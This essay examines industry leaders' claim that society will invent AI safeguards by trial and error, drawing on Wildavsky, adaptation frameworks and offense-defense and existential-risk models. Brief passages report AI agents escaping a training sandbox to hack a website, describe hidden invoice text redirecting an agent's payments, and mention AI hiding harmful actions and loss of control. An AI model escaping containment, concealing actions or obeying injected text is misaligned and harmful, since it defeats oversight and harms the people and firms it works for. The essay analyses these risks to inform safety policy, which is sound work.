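# Will Society Invent the Safeguards AI Needs? Industry Leaders' Optimism and How It Is Assessed

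## What do industry leaders say will make AI safe?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human thought. Current systems write text and computer code, look for disease in medical scans and drive cars. The newest, called agents, plan a task and operate other programs to carry it out. Criminals can use AI to commit fraud or break into computers, a small group might use it to develop a pathogen, and AI systems sometimes act in ways their designers did not intend. Some researchers fear that a future system could escape human control altogether.

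Several heads of large technology companies say AI will become safe much as cars and aircraft did. Manufacturers, legislators and drivers added seat belts, speed limits and driving tests after cars were already in use, as the dangers became clear. These executives expect researchers, companies and regulators to develop safeguards for AI in the same way.

A safeguard is anything that lowers the chance or the harm of a failure. It can be a device (a seat belt), a rule (a speed limit), an institution (a licensing office) or a habit (looking before crossing). A safety monitor is a safeguard specific to AI, a system that watches what an AI does and warns, blocks or stops it. The distributed invention of safeguards is the claim that many independent people and bodies, with no central plan, will produce the safeguards AI needs. Those who make this claim mostly expect it to happen by trial and error,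 as people use a technology, observe its failures and correct them. The alternative is anticipation, which means using testing, restriction or delay to prevent a harm before it occurs. The two can be combined, as aircraft makers do, so the dispute is largely over how much of each AI requires.

### Jensen Huang's case

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made the argument most fully in a May 2026 stage interview with CNBC's Becky Quick, transcribed in the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI*. Huang said the industry has to make AI safe because only the industry knows how. When Quick asked how, he answered that "there's a lot of technology yet to invent" and that the task was no different from making an aircraft safe. An airliner has redundant systems, so that one fault does not bring it down, and different kinds of sensors, so that they are unlikely to fail together.

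Quick objected that a plane cannot decide to fly itself into the ground. Huang turned to guardrails, the limits that developers build into a chatbot to prevent unwanted behaviour. He said these had improved greatly in two years. No engineer can foresee every malfunction, so "you have to kind of try it out in the marketplace". He called this "unfortunate but true", and said that today's planes, cars and healthcare systems also became safe through use. People still find ways to make chatbots misbehave, and companies repair the fault each time.

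That is a clear example of trial and error, but it doesn't answer Quick's objection. Repairing faults as they appear suits a machine that breaks, but it is less clear that this suits one that chooses a harmful action and might also hide it.

Huang sees a role for government, mostly in regulating how AI is used. He thinks a medical scanner that uses AI should meet the rules for medical instruments, and a self-driving car should have to pass a driving test, as a person does. He also wants countries to agree not to deploy AI against each other, and cites the agreements on chemicals and nuclear technology. He accepts only the first half of the old Silicon Valley motto "move fast and break things." He said firms should move fast because better technology is safer, and that he would rather ride in a modern car than in one from a century ago.

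His answer on hacking comes nearest to distributed invention. Quick raised Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic whose use the US administration wanted to keep to a small group for fear of what hackers might do with it. Huang's remedy was a great many weak defenders in place of one strong one. Companies would run cheap open-source models, which anyone can download, as "swarms of white blood cells" that detect a threat and close the door on it. An attacker has to choose which front door to try, he reasoned, and there are more doors than attackers. (The usual reply in computer security is that the attacker needs only one of them open.)

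Quick then asked Huang about AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that there is a 20 to 30 percent chance of AI ending human existence. Huang gave no figure of his own, but said Hinton was wrong to overlook all the capable people working to prevent it. By Huang's count, they outnumber the people making AI smarter ten to one. His greatest concern was that frightening stories would discourage Americans from using AI.

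*Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* (Boak, 2026) reports an interview a month later, on 16 June, in which Huang recalled that people once portrayed cars as killers of children. He said the world then changed its norms by building sidewalks and crosswalks and stopping children from playing in the road. "We need to create new social norms," he said of AI, adding that it also needs some government regulation and safety standards. Engineers made aircraft safer by altering them, but in Huang's account of cars, society changed the streets and where children played while the cars stayed the same.

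### Earlier versions

The comparison with aircraft is at least ten years old. *Mark Zuckerberg: We shouldn't worry about AI overtaking humans* (Business Insider) reports that Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), used it in early 2016, when Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of the publisher Axel Springer, interviewed him for the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag*. The occasion was the first Axel Springer Award, which Zuckerberg received (Baltic Media, 2016). Obsolete, a newsletter that has collected executives' statements on AI risk, quotes the passage at length. "Along the way, we will also figure out how to make it safe," Zuckerberg said. He compared people who worry about AI to someone in the 1800s worrying that planes might one day crash. "People developed planes first and then took care of flight safety," he said, and he thought nobody would have built a plane if they had put safety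 first.

Zuckerberg argued against blocking AI progress on the grounds that planes came before flight safety and that caution would have prevented planes. The order of events does not establish that caution would have had that effect. He also said that self-driving cars would prevent road deaths and that AI would help doctors diagnose disease, so blocking progress was "probably one of the worst things you can do".

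Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, used the past as his main evidence in 2023, whereas Zuckerberg used planes as an illustration. Gates's blog post of 11 July 2023, in the extract that OODA Loop reprinted, opens with cars, personal computers and the internet, and says that people came out of all these changes "better off in the end". Kelly quoted his line "We've done it before" for CNN in *Bill Gates says AI risks are real but nothing we can't handle*. Gates ends the post, *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, by calling past success "the best reason to believe that we can manage the risks".

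Most of Gates's examples were rules. *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) quotes a passage in which he wrote that society adopted speed limits, safety standards, licensing and drunk-driving laws instead of banning cars. He credited the nuclear non-proliferation regime, despite its faults, with preventing all-out nuclear war. He expected AI to help with the problems it creates, for instance by detecting deepfakes (realistic fake video and images). He opposed a temporary halt to new AI, arguing that cybercriminals would not stop when everyone else did.

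Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, placed his trust in experts. At the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2024, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked whether he had any faith that the government, or somebody, would find a way to avoid the threat to human existence from "superintelligent" AI. "I have faith that researchers will figure out to avoid that," Altman replied, according to Morrow's *Sam Altman, AI's biggest star, sure hopes someone figures out*. He said the smartest people in the world would work on the technical problems, helped by deep learning, the technique behind present AI. He sounded less sure of politics, since even a technically safe system would require governments to coordinate globally, which "seems challenging". Morrow objected that this was "a lot of assuming" and that neither Altman nor his peers explain what figuring it out would involve.

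In the same month, Altman gave a broader answer on Fox News, which Obsolete also records. Asked about a tool that decides to take over, he said that "society itself is vastly smarter and more capable than any one person" and that people already know how to live with institutions more capable than themselves. His condition was a reasonably level playing field.

### Where the leaders disagree

By October 2026, Altman and Huang openly disagreed about how much failure to accept. Altman told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. He thought that guaranteeing against hacking and fraud was not worth losing those benefits, but he would not accept the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI.

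Huang took the opposite view on hacking. "I'm willing to accept no incidents of cybersecurity," he told Fortune in an interview published on 14 October (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity*). (Nolan credits Altman's "bad things" remark to *Vanity Fair*, while Stanciuc credits Politico.) Huang said stronger containment and monitoring would have prevented every incident so far. His precedent was the web in its early years, when people could pick up a virus just by opening a page. Browsers ended most of that by keeping websites isolated from the rest of the computer. He said AI agents should likewise work inside a sealed container.

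The example is a little awkward for Huang, because the isolation came after the infections. The main incident Nolan recalls is awkward too. Some months earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's own agents had escaped from their training sandbox, a kind of container, and hacked the website of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Huang can answer that the sandbox was too weak, but someone would still have to show that a stronger one holds before relying on it.

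Altman's tolerance fits trial and error, which needs failures to learn from. Huang's zero tolerance is hard to reconcile with that approach, or with his advice in May to try products out in the marketplace. His two statements are compatible if small malfunctions are acceptable and break-ins are not. But then hacking has to be anticipated, and somebody has to decide beforehand which failures society can accept and learn from.

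Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants more effort to anticipate problems in general. Anthropic and OpenAI both train frontier models, the most capable AI models. Anthropic has proposed legal rules for these models, and in September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Stanciuc reports that Altman backed this call the same day and said OpenAI would give outside testers the same access as its staff. Altman said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety, not business pressure, must set the company's speed. But he told Politico that the two companies still differ significantly on regulation. Huang did not accept the alarm or the slower pace. According to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, he said the same month that he wanted the industry to develop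 AI "as fast as we can".

### The prediction and the policy

These statements often conflate a prediction that safeguards will come and a policy of not slowing AI down or regulating it early. A person can accept the prediction and reject the policy. Altman has partly done this, since he expected researchers to succeed and now backs a slower pace. A slower pace might help the prediction come true by giving researchers more time.

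Laws also need people to propose them and get them passed. Most of what Gates listed in 2023 as society's answer to the car was legislation. Someone who opposes rules for AI because they believe society always finds the right ones is relying on other people to push for those rules anyway.

Opposing a pause does not require believing that safeguards will succeed. Gates's objection, that criminals would carry on regardless, has the same force for someone who expects them to fail. Gates has since become far more pessimistic. According to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), in August 2026 he saw "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the present course. He wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide but did not expect one.

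The prediction that society will invent safeguards supports opposing a slowdown or early rules only if one of two further claims is true. Either safeguards will come as soon and work as well without those measures, or the harm in the meantime will be smaller than the harm from delay. Zuckerberg argued that delay would do harm, citing road deaths and missed diagnoses, but he took for granted how soon safeguards would come.

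An executive who "supports regulation" has also not committed to much until they say what should be regulated. Huang's examples are finished products, the scanner and the self-driving car, while Anthropic's proposal concerns the frontier models themselves, whatever products they end up in. Someone could want strict rules for AI in hospitals and none for training models.

### Five premises behind the prediction

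The executives seldom explain why they expect society to develop safeguards. Their prediction rests on five premises and loses much of its support if any one of them is false.

1. Enough people and money go to safety. Altman's "smartest people in the world" and Huang's ten-to-one ratio both belong here. Head counts settle only part of the matter, since a hard enough problem can defeat a large workforce.

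2. Failures are visible, and people can correct them. Huang's cycle of misuse and repair works only if someone notices the misuse. He told Quick that engineers must know how AI is built, or they could not keep improving it. Morrow writes that AI researchers admit they do not understand precisely how it works. Both can be true: farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing about genes. But a developer in that position may see that a model has misbehaved and have no clear idea what to repair.

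3. Those who can act have reason to. A company loses customers when its product plainly fails them. It has less reason to prevent an externality, a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who profit from it, such as the damage to a hospital that a hacker attacks with an AI model. Companies are responding to market incentives that may conflict with what is best for society, Gates argued in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). Frontier developers do publish safety frameworks, their own rules on which dangers they test for and what they do when they find them. Gates's verdict on self-regulation was "No, thanks!" Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, is more hopeful and has argued that a grave enough danger will rally people against it.

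4. Safeguards arrive in time. Planes first and flight safety afterwards means crashes in between, and the survivors learn from them. Nobody could do that after an irreversible failure, one after which society can no longer correct course, such as human extinction or permanent loss of control over AI. Altman's exception for loss of control concedes as much. Lesser delays matter too. Attackers are gaining new capabilities faster than defenders can fix the weaknesses, warns Gates, in an abridged repost titled *Guest essay*, citing cybersecurity experts he knows. He also complained, CTV News reported, that no one has a credible plan for managing the transition. A believer in distributed invention could answer that the car never had one either.

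5. History supports all this. Much depends on the reference class, the set of past cases from which one estimates the odds of a new case. Cars and airliners make an encouraging set. But AI is also a dual-use technology, one with both beneficial uses and military or criminal ones, and that puts it in the company of nuclear physics and chemistry. Makrehchi (2025), an engineer at Ontario Tech University, gives the premise a scholarly form: past disruptions "eventually became governable through new norms and institutions". Yet Makrehchi also likens the risks of AI to those of nuclear technology, with its irreversible and global externalities. Gates no longer accepts the premise at all. Looking back on earlier revolutions "is no guide for this one", he told *Wired* in January 2025, in a passage quoted in investingLive's *Bill Gates says prior macro-economic analogies don't apply to AI* (2025).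 By August 2026 he was calling such analogies "misleading", because the world has no experience with a technology that spreads so quickly or that can "think and move like a human".

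## How could safeguards arise without a central plan?

The fullest argument for the executives' prediction is in *Searching for Safety* (1988) by Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The book covers nuclear power, chemicals, lawsuits and the human body's defences against disease. Wildavsky asked whether societies become safer by preventing dangers or by learning to recover from them, and he strongly favoured recovery.

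### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

In the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, or control "by a central mind", with "resilience", the ability to cope with dangers once they have appeared. A government that bans a drug practises anticipation, while an industry that can develop new drugs for new diseases gives society resilience. Trial and error builds resilience, because people who have dealt with many small failures are better prepared for the next one.

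His main reason was how little people can know in advance. Aaron and Adam Wildavsky explain in an article for Econlib that preventing a harm requires knowing what will happen, when, and how to stop it without making things worse. Recovery takes much less foresight because it draws on resources that suit almost any problem, such as money, knowledge and working organisations.

No one can guard against everything. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written within days of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) argued that the harms that might happen are endless compared with those that have happened. A society that tries to prevent them all raises costs until small firms can't compete, which leaves a few large organisations to deal with its risks. He expected these organisations to respond late and in the same way, so an unexpected danger would do more damage.

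Wildavsky also regarded wealth as a safeguard. In *Richer is Safer*, Wildavsky (1980) wrote that between 1870 and 1970, safety from accidents and disease rose with every increase in wealth, except possibly at the highest levels. The Econlib article reports that the American death rate from pneumonia and influenza has fallen by 88 percent since the early 1900s. It also cites an estimate that a 15 percent rise in income does about as much for a 45-year-old factory worker's safety as removing every hazard from his workplace. If that is right, a rule that slows growth causes deaths, though nobody can identify the people who die because of it.

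Bans can also push people towards something worse. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, gives the example that blocking nuclear plants leaves people burning more coal and wood. Needless precautions that raise air fares put more people on the roads. Zuckerberg applies the same argument to AI when he points to road deaths and missed diagnoses.

The link between wealth and safety is weaker among people who are already rich. Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety* for the *Cato Journal*, had no major disagreement with the book, but noted that people in relatively poor Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, made the more damaging objection that Wildavsky credited trial and error with a safety record that governments had helped to produce. Many "new" hazards were old ones that scientists had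 only just discovered, and public health monitoring, which governments set up in advance, accounts for some of the fall in deaths. Short also complained that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and paid little attention to who suffers from errors.

Wildavsky preferred anticipation to trial and error where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. He wanted society to sample the unknown "in small doses". He was willing to let parts of a system fail so that the whole could adapt, but only if a failed part did not disable its backups. In his 1979 letter, he said he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the energy industry, because a society with varied energy sources can switch when one disappoints. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that people who think the slightest error could spread into catastrophe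 need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

These exceptions matter for AI. If thousands of firms rely on the same few models, one flaw can affect all of them at once, so the harm may not come in small doses. Someone who believes AI could cause an irreversible failure can accept Wildavsky's whole theory and still want anticipation for that case.

### From a failure to a fix

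Trial and error is a cycle in which people use a system, it fails, someone detects the failure, someone diagnoses it, someone fixes it, and the fix spreads. Different people carry out each step, nobody has to be in charge, and the cycle can stall at any point. Suppose a firm lets an AI agent pay its suppliers' invoices, and a criminal discovers that hidden text in an invoice makes the agent send the money elsewhere.

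The cycle starts when the firm decides to use the agent. A ban would prevent that, and so might the fear of ruin. Insurance could ease that fear. Katzman points out that it spreads losses and so lets people take more risks. But an insurer has to calculate a risk before it can price it, which is hard when an agent has been on sale for six months and has almost no claims history. Short recalls the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can calculate, and uncertainty, which they cannot.

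Then the agent fails and the payment is stolen. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) argues that people can learn well from an error if its effects are bearable and they get clear information about it fairly soon. The theft probably meets both conditions, since the firm can survive the loss and the unpaid supplier will complain.

Detection is harder when victims do not know they have been harmed. Morone and Woodhouse write that persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and that evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. Short adds that companies cut corners for short-term gain and that governments sometimes hide information. The firm in the example may also prefer to keep its payment to a thief secret.

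Engineers, or independent investigators like those who examine air crashes, work out what caused a failure. Lawsuits can help by forcing a company to hand over its records. The cause is harder to identify when several things change together. Morone and Woodhouse give the example of a police department that changes its tactics shortly before crime falls. The tactics may have worked, or the economy may have improved. A developer has the same problem if it updates its model while customers rewrite the instructions they give it.

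The developer's engineers might fix the agent, or the firm might have a person approve large payments. The threat of a lawsuit gives both the developer and the firm a reason to act. Wildavsky admired the older form of tort law, the law that lets injured people sue for compensation, because courts fitted the remedy to the harm after it happened. He thought judges had spoiled it by holding firms liable even when they were not at fault, which led doctors to order unnecessary tests and companies to withhold new products. This hostility surprised Katzman, who saw the tort system as a major source of resilience. Short doubted that the system had done much to deter companies from causing injuries that show up years later.

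Finally, everyone else with the same weakness has to adopt the fix. Standards bodies can write it into their specifications, insurers can demand it and regulators can enforce it. AI has an advantage because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every customer overnight, though it can't change copies people have downloaded. But people sometimes ignore fixes they know about. In 1981 an electrical fire sent toxic soot through a state office building in Binghamton, New York. The state's fire code required sealed ventilation shafts near such machine rooms, which would have contained the soot, but the state had exempted itself. Short takes the case from a book by the sociologist Lee Clarke.

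Morone and Woodhouse studied how the United States had handled five risks, including toxic chemicals, nuclear power and genetic engineering. They found no catastrophe up to that point. They also found that regulators had guarded against the worst outcomes and tested in advance instead of only waiting for errors, though not always as cautiously as the two would have liked. Where a technology does not suit trial and error, they advise changing the conditions until it does, by limiting the damage first if errors could be severe and trying several approaches at once if results will come late. Flight simulators, for example, let pilots learn from mistakes without crashing real planes.

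Safeguards do not require a central plan for all of technology, but somebody has to plan each trial. The record Morone and Woodhouse describe offers little support for distributed invention in which people simply release products and wait.

### Where society can intervene

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how an AI capability leads to damage. A developer creates the capability, various users get access to it, and someone uses it in a way that could do harm. An initial harm follows, which then has a wider impact. Developers and governments can intervene early by not building the capability or by restricting who gets it. The paper concentrates on what society can do once people have it, which it calls adaptation. Society can avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm when the use happens anyway, or remedy the impact afterwards.

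One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Avoidance means making the attack harder or less attractive, for instance through international agreements to track and prosecute such groups. Defence means stopping the attack from cutting the power. Grid operators can use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their systems, and share warnings with each other. Remedy means reducing the damage from a power cut, for instance through backup generators in hospitals, engineers who have practised restarting the grid, and a compensation scheme that spreads the cost.

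No single measure in this example has to work perfectly. The generators would also help in a storm, and the hospital doesn't need to know which AI model the attackers used. This is resilience in Wildavsky's sense, a general capacity people can build without predicting the particular danger.

Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation will matter more as restrictions become harder to maintain. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more developers can build such models, and some will release them without protections or with protections that users can remove.

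Their framework supports the optimists by identifying many places to intervene and many people who could do it, but it gives less support to the idea that people will act unprompted. They write that adaptation arises spontaneously "to some extent" but usually benefits from deliberate planning. They want governments to set up incident reporting and fund research into AI's risks. They also point out that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its dangers, and that AI's part in a harm is often harder to trace than tobacco's.

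Another of their examples, a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, is harder to fit into the framework. They suggest that government agencies remove harmful AI systems from critical roles, much as antitrust agencies act against companies. That works only while the agencies still have the power to do it and can judge which systems are harmful without relying on those systems for advice.

### Releasing AI in steps, and faster

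OpenAI's version of trial and error is iterative deployment, in which it tries to release models in small steps so that society can adjust to each before the next arrives. The company learns how people use and misuse each model, and everyone else gets a rough idea of what is coming. "Society and the model will evolve together," Altman said in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). He was arguing that people in general, not a handful of companies, should steer AI.

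Altman also admitted that in 2023 he had expected GPT-4 to disrupt business much sooner than it did. Companies first had to change their software, budgets and compliance processes. He now thinks the delay is good because it makes the transition "smoother and slower".

Slow adoption is less reassuring than it sounds, because compliance processes delay the organisations that have them but not criminals. It may hold back a hospital's defences more than the attacks on them. Iterative deployment also depends on having enough time between releases to find failures and fix them. If a new model arrives every few months and a fix takes a year to spread, people are always adjusting to a model that developers have already replaced.

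Bernardi and colleagues recommend a related practice, staged release, in which a developer gives a new model to a few users and then gradually widens access. This gives defenders some time before everyone has the model. A developer can combine staged release with iterative deployment, but it cannot control what its competitors release in the meantime.

Goldman Sachs reports that when others were calling for a pause, Huang argued for developing AI as fast as possible "because safety requires technology". His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its predictions to train the chatbot. "We need a bunch more technology like that," he said.

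Huang has a point about the order of events. Researchers could hardly have trained a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests before they had one that understood requests. So some safeguards need progress in AI, but not all progress in AI makes people safer. Faster work on safety monitors lowers the risk, while faster work on agents that can break into computers raises it until the monitors catch up. Training on human feedback, Huang's own example, does some of both, because it also made chatbots more useful, which can help criminals too.

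Huang would need to show that speeding up everything speeds up the safeguards more than the dangers. His comparison with modern cars doesn't show this, because a new AI model may be able to cause kinds of harm that the previous model couldn't, while modern cars can do much the same kinds of harm as old ones.

Huang is closer to Wildavsky on regulation. He rejects a "universal, galactic, planetary" system of governance for AI because nobody could know enough to run it, and he would leave each product to its existing regulator. This lets people who know the product make the decisions, but aviation and medicines regulators would not cover a general-purpose model that helps someone hack a hospital.

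### Can many weak defenders beat a strong attacker?

Of the executives, Huang has offered the most specific mechanism, a swarm of cheap AI defenders. He said in the Milken Institute interview that a company can count on its defenders having more AI than an attacker, even though it can't count on having better AI.

With AI, attackers may not have to be nearly as selective about targets as Huang assumed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that the number of attacks used to be limited because they needed skilled people to pick the targets and write the deceptive messages. With AI doing this work, one group can attack far more targets. Having many defenders also helps less than Huang suggests, because they are spread out. A model guarding a bank doesn't protect the clinic next door unless it shares what it detects.

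The defender also has to cover every weak point. If a company has 1,000 entry points, and each independently has a 99.9 percent chance of withstanding attack, the chance that all of them do is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent.

Layers of defence help to offset this. If each layer independently stops nine attacks in ten, six layers let through one attack in a million, and each further layer cancels out a tenfold increase in attacks. This is the best numerical argument for Huang's side, but it fails if the layers share a weakness. A swarm of copies of one open-source model would have the same blind spots, and attackers could download the model and practise on it. Huang's many defenders would therefore need to differ from each other.

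The discussion so far takes each side's strength as given, but in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe examine what happens as both sides invest more. They use contest success functions, formulas that turn each side's investment into its chance of winning. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at low levels and the defender at high levels. An article in War on the Rocks explains why this happens with software. At first, extra searching mostly helps attackers find flaws that defenders have missed, but eventually defenders find every flaw, leaving attackers none to exploit.

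A much simpler calculation gives a similar pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, an attacker and a defender search for them independently and equally well, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If each side finds a share *q* of the flaws, the attacker is left with 100 × *q* × (1 − *q*) usable ones on average.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Average number only the attacker finds | Chance the attacker has at least one |
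| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | about 10% |

The attacker has the most flaws to exploit when both sides find half of them. Beyond that point the defender gains, but an attacker may need only one flaw, so the defender is hardly safer when both sides find 90 percent than when both find 10 percent. The defender becomes much safer only when the search is almost complete.

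So Huang could be right about where cheap and plentiful AI eventually leads but wrong about the years before that. That period could be long, because programmers keep writing code with new flaws, and each flaw that is found must still be repaired on every computer that has it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's idea to organisations with weaker defences. A small hospital that installs repairs late could remain exposed long after the large banks are fairly safe.

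A head start would help the defender more than equal access does. If the defender in the toy calculation finds 99 percent of the flaws and the attacker finds half, the attacker has an average of 0.5 usable flaws, compared with 25 when both find half. Bernardi and colleagues recommend something similar, with defenders using the most capable AI to repair weaknesses before attackers can exploit them with widely available models. Mythos was kept within a small group for the same reason. Huang's answer to Mythos, by contrast, was open-source models for everyone. Those models may well be worth having too, but attackers would get them at the same time as defenders.

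Nobody has a general answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attack and nine that it favours defence, and concludes that AI will strengthen some and weaken others. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether a technology has a fixed balance. It points out that even defensive weapons, such as missiles that shoot down other missiles, can make a conflict less stable. The essay presents some defensive uses of AI as promising, provided that people think hard about the institutions that will have to run them.

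## Will a society that sees the danger pay enough to reduce it?

Safety monitors, testing and backup generators cost money, so somebody has to want them enough to pay. Google's Sundar Pichai expects people to want them more as the danger grows. He made this argument on an episode of Lex Fridman's podcast that PPC Land (2025) dates to 5 June 2025. Fridman put his own "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys human civilisation, at about 10 percent and asked for Pichai's.

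In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Pichai calls the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but gives no figure. He says the risk has a "self-modulating aspect" because, if the probability is high, people will eventually unite to reduce it. He says he is optimistic because he has faith in humanity to respond.

Warnings sometimes prevent what they warn of. A town that expects a flood can build a levee and stay dry. How much a warning helps depends on how strongly people respond and on what they do once the danger starts to shrink.

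### A small model of Pichai's argument

The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent if nobody tries to prevent it, and an all-out effort would remove 90 percent of that risk, leaving 4 percent. Suppose also that people's effort, as a share of an all-out effort, equals the risk they perceive. If they think the risk is 30 percent, they make 30 percent of the full effort. When people perceive the remaining risk *p* correctly,

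*p* = 0.4 × (1 − 0.9*p*)

and *p* is about 29 percent. To see why it settles there, start with people who see a 40 percent risk. They make 40 percent of the full effort, which cuts the risk to about 26 percent. They then relax, and the risk climbs back to about 31 percent. The swings get smaller until effort and risk match.

| How people respond | Remaining risk |
| --- | --- |
| They make no effort | 40% |
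| They perceive half the risk | 34% |
| They perceive the risk correctly | 29% |
| They perceive twice the risk | 23% |
| They perceive it correctly and try five times as hard | 14% |

Society's response lowers the risk but can't remove it, because people fear the danger less and make less effort as the risk falls. People will also do less if Pichai persuades them that humanity will deal with the danger, because they will perceive less of it. Fewer frightening stories, which Huang wants, would have the same effect, unless those stories exaggerate so much that people stop believing any warning.

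The model may be too pessimistic for two reasons. Laws and institutions can outlast the fear that produced them. People may also go to great lengths to reduce a small risk, as they did with Covid-19. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of national income when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. But Covid was already killing people, and everyone could follow the death count. The risk that AI will escape control in five years gives people much less to react to.

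### Do richer societies buy more safety?

Economists have a more careful version of Pichai's argument, in which people buy more safety as they get richer. A second car adds less to someone's life than the first did, while a richer person has more to lose by dying. So a society that keeps getting richer should become less willing to risk its survival.

*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), assumes that AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but has a chance *δ* per year of ending humanity. If society uses AI for *T* years, the probability of survival is e^(−*δT*). In this model, society should stop using AI when a year of life becomes worth *g*/*δ* years of consumption. If *g* is 10 percent and *δ* is 1 percent, that threshold is ten years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six years of an average person's consumption, so society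 should keep using AI until that value rises to ten.

How long that takes depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society then uses the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and society stops after four and a half years with a 4 percent risk. If *δ* is 2 percent, it shouldn't start at all in either case. Jones says he made up the values of *δ*, and the results depend heavily on them. He also finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI would greatly extend their lives.

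In that model, society can only decide when to stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let it buy safety instead. Their risk function is

*δ*(*t*) = *k* × *A*(*t*)^*α* × *x*(*t*)^*β*

Here *δ*(*t*) is the hazard rate, the chance per year of an existential catastrophe at time *t* if none has happened yet. *A*(*t*) is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume. *x*(*t*) is the fraction of that maximum they do consume, and they give up the rest for safety. The exponent *α* measures how strongly better technology raises the danger, *β* measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers it, and *k* is a constant that sets the overall level of risk. (The paper writes *k* as a *δ* with a bar over it.)

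Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. When technology doubles, the hazard doubles too. But people can now halve *x* without consuming less, which divides the hazard by four. The hazard ends up at half its original level. This works whenever *β* is larger than *α*. If it isn't, people can keep the hazard from rising only by consuming less and less.

The chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the hazard rates, added up over all future time, come to a finite number. That chance is then e raised to minus that number. A constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year adds up to infinity, so catastrophe is eventually certain, although the chance of surviving a thousand years is 37 percent. If the same hazard halved every century, the chance of surviving forever would be about 87 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that when *β* is larger than *α* and policy is the best possible, the total is finite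 only if *γ* is greater than 1. Well-being then has a ceiling, and rich people prefer safety to more consumption.

Under these conditions the hazard rises and then falls. The paper calls this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have described for pollution. In the paper's illustrative run, the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent.

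If that run starts in 1949, as the paper suggests, society gives up nothing for safety until about 2049. The paper acknowledges that this abrupt start is unappealing and shows that small changes to the formula remove it. With the same inputs, which include economic growth of 2 percent a year, the hazard eventually falls by only about 0.4 percent a year, so halving it takes about 170 years. If AI made growth ten times faster, halving the hazard would take 17 years, which could still be too slow for a danger that arrives within a few years.

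Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give the best theoretical support for Huang's advice to go fast. Faster growth shortens the time people spend with each dangerous technology and makes them rich enough to pay for safety sooner. In the illustrative run, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

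This holds for dangers that come from having a technology. When the danger comes from developing new ones, speed can increase it, for instance if running ten risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another. The 2024 paper also warns against reading it as a case against regulation. Growth lowers risk in the model largely because it "hastens the day when regulation is severe", so an executive who cites the model in favour of speed should also expect strict regulation later.

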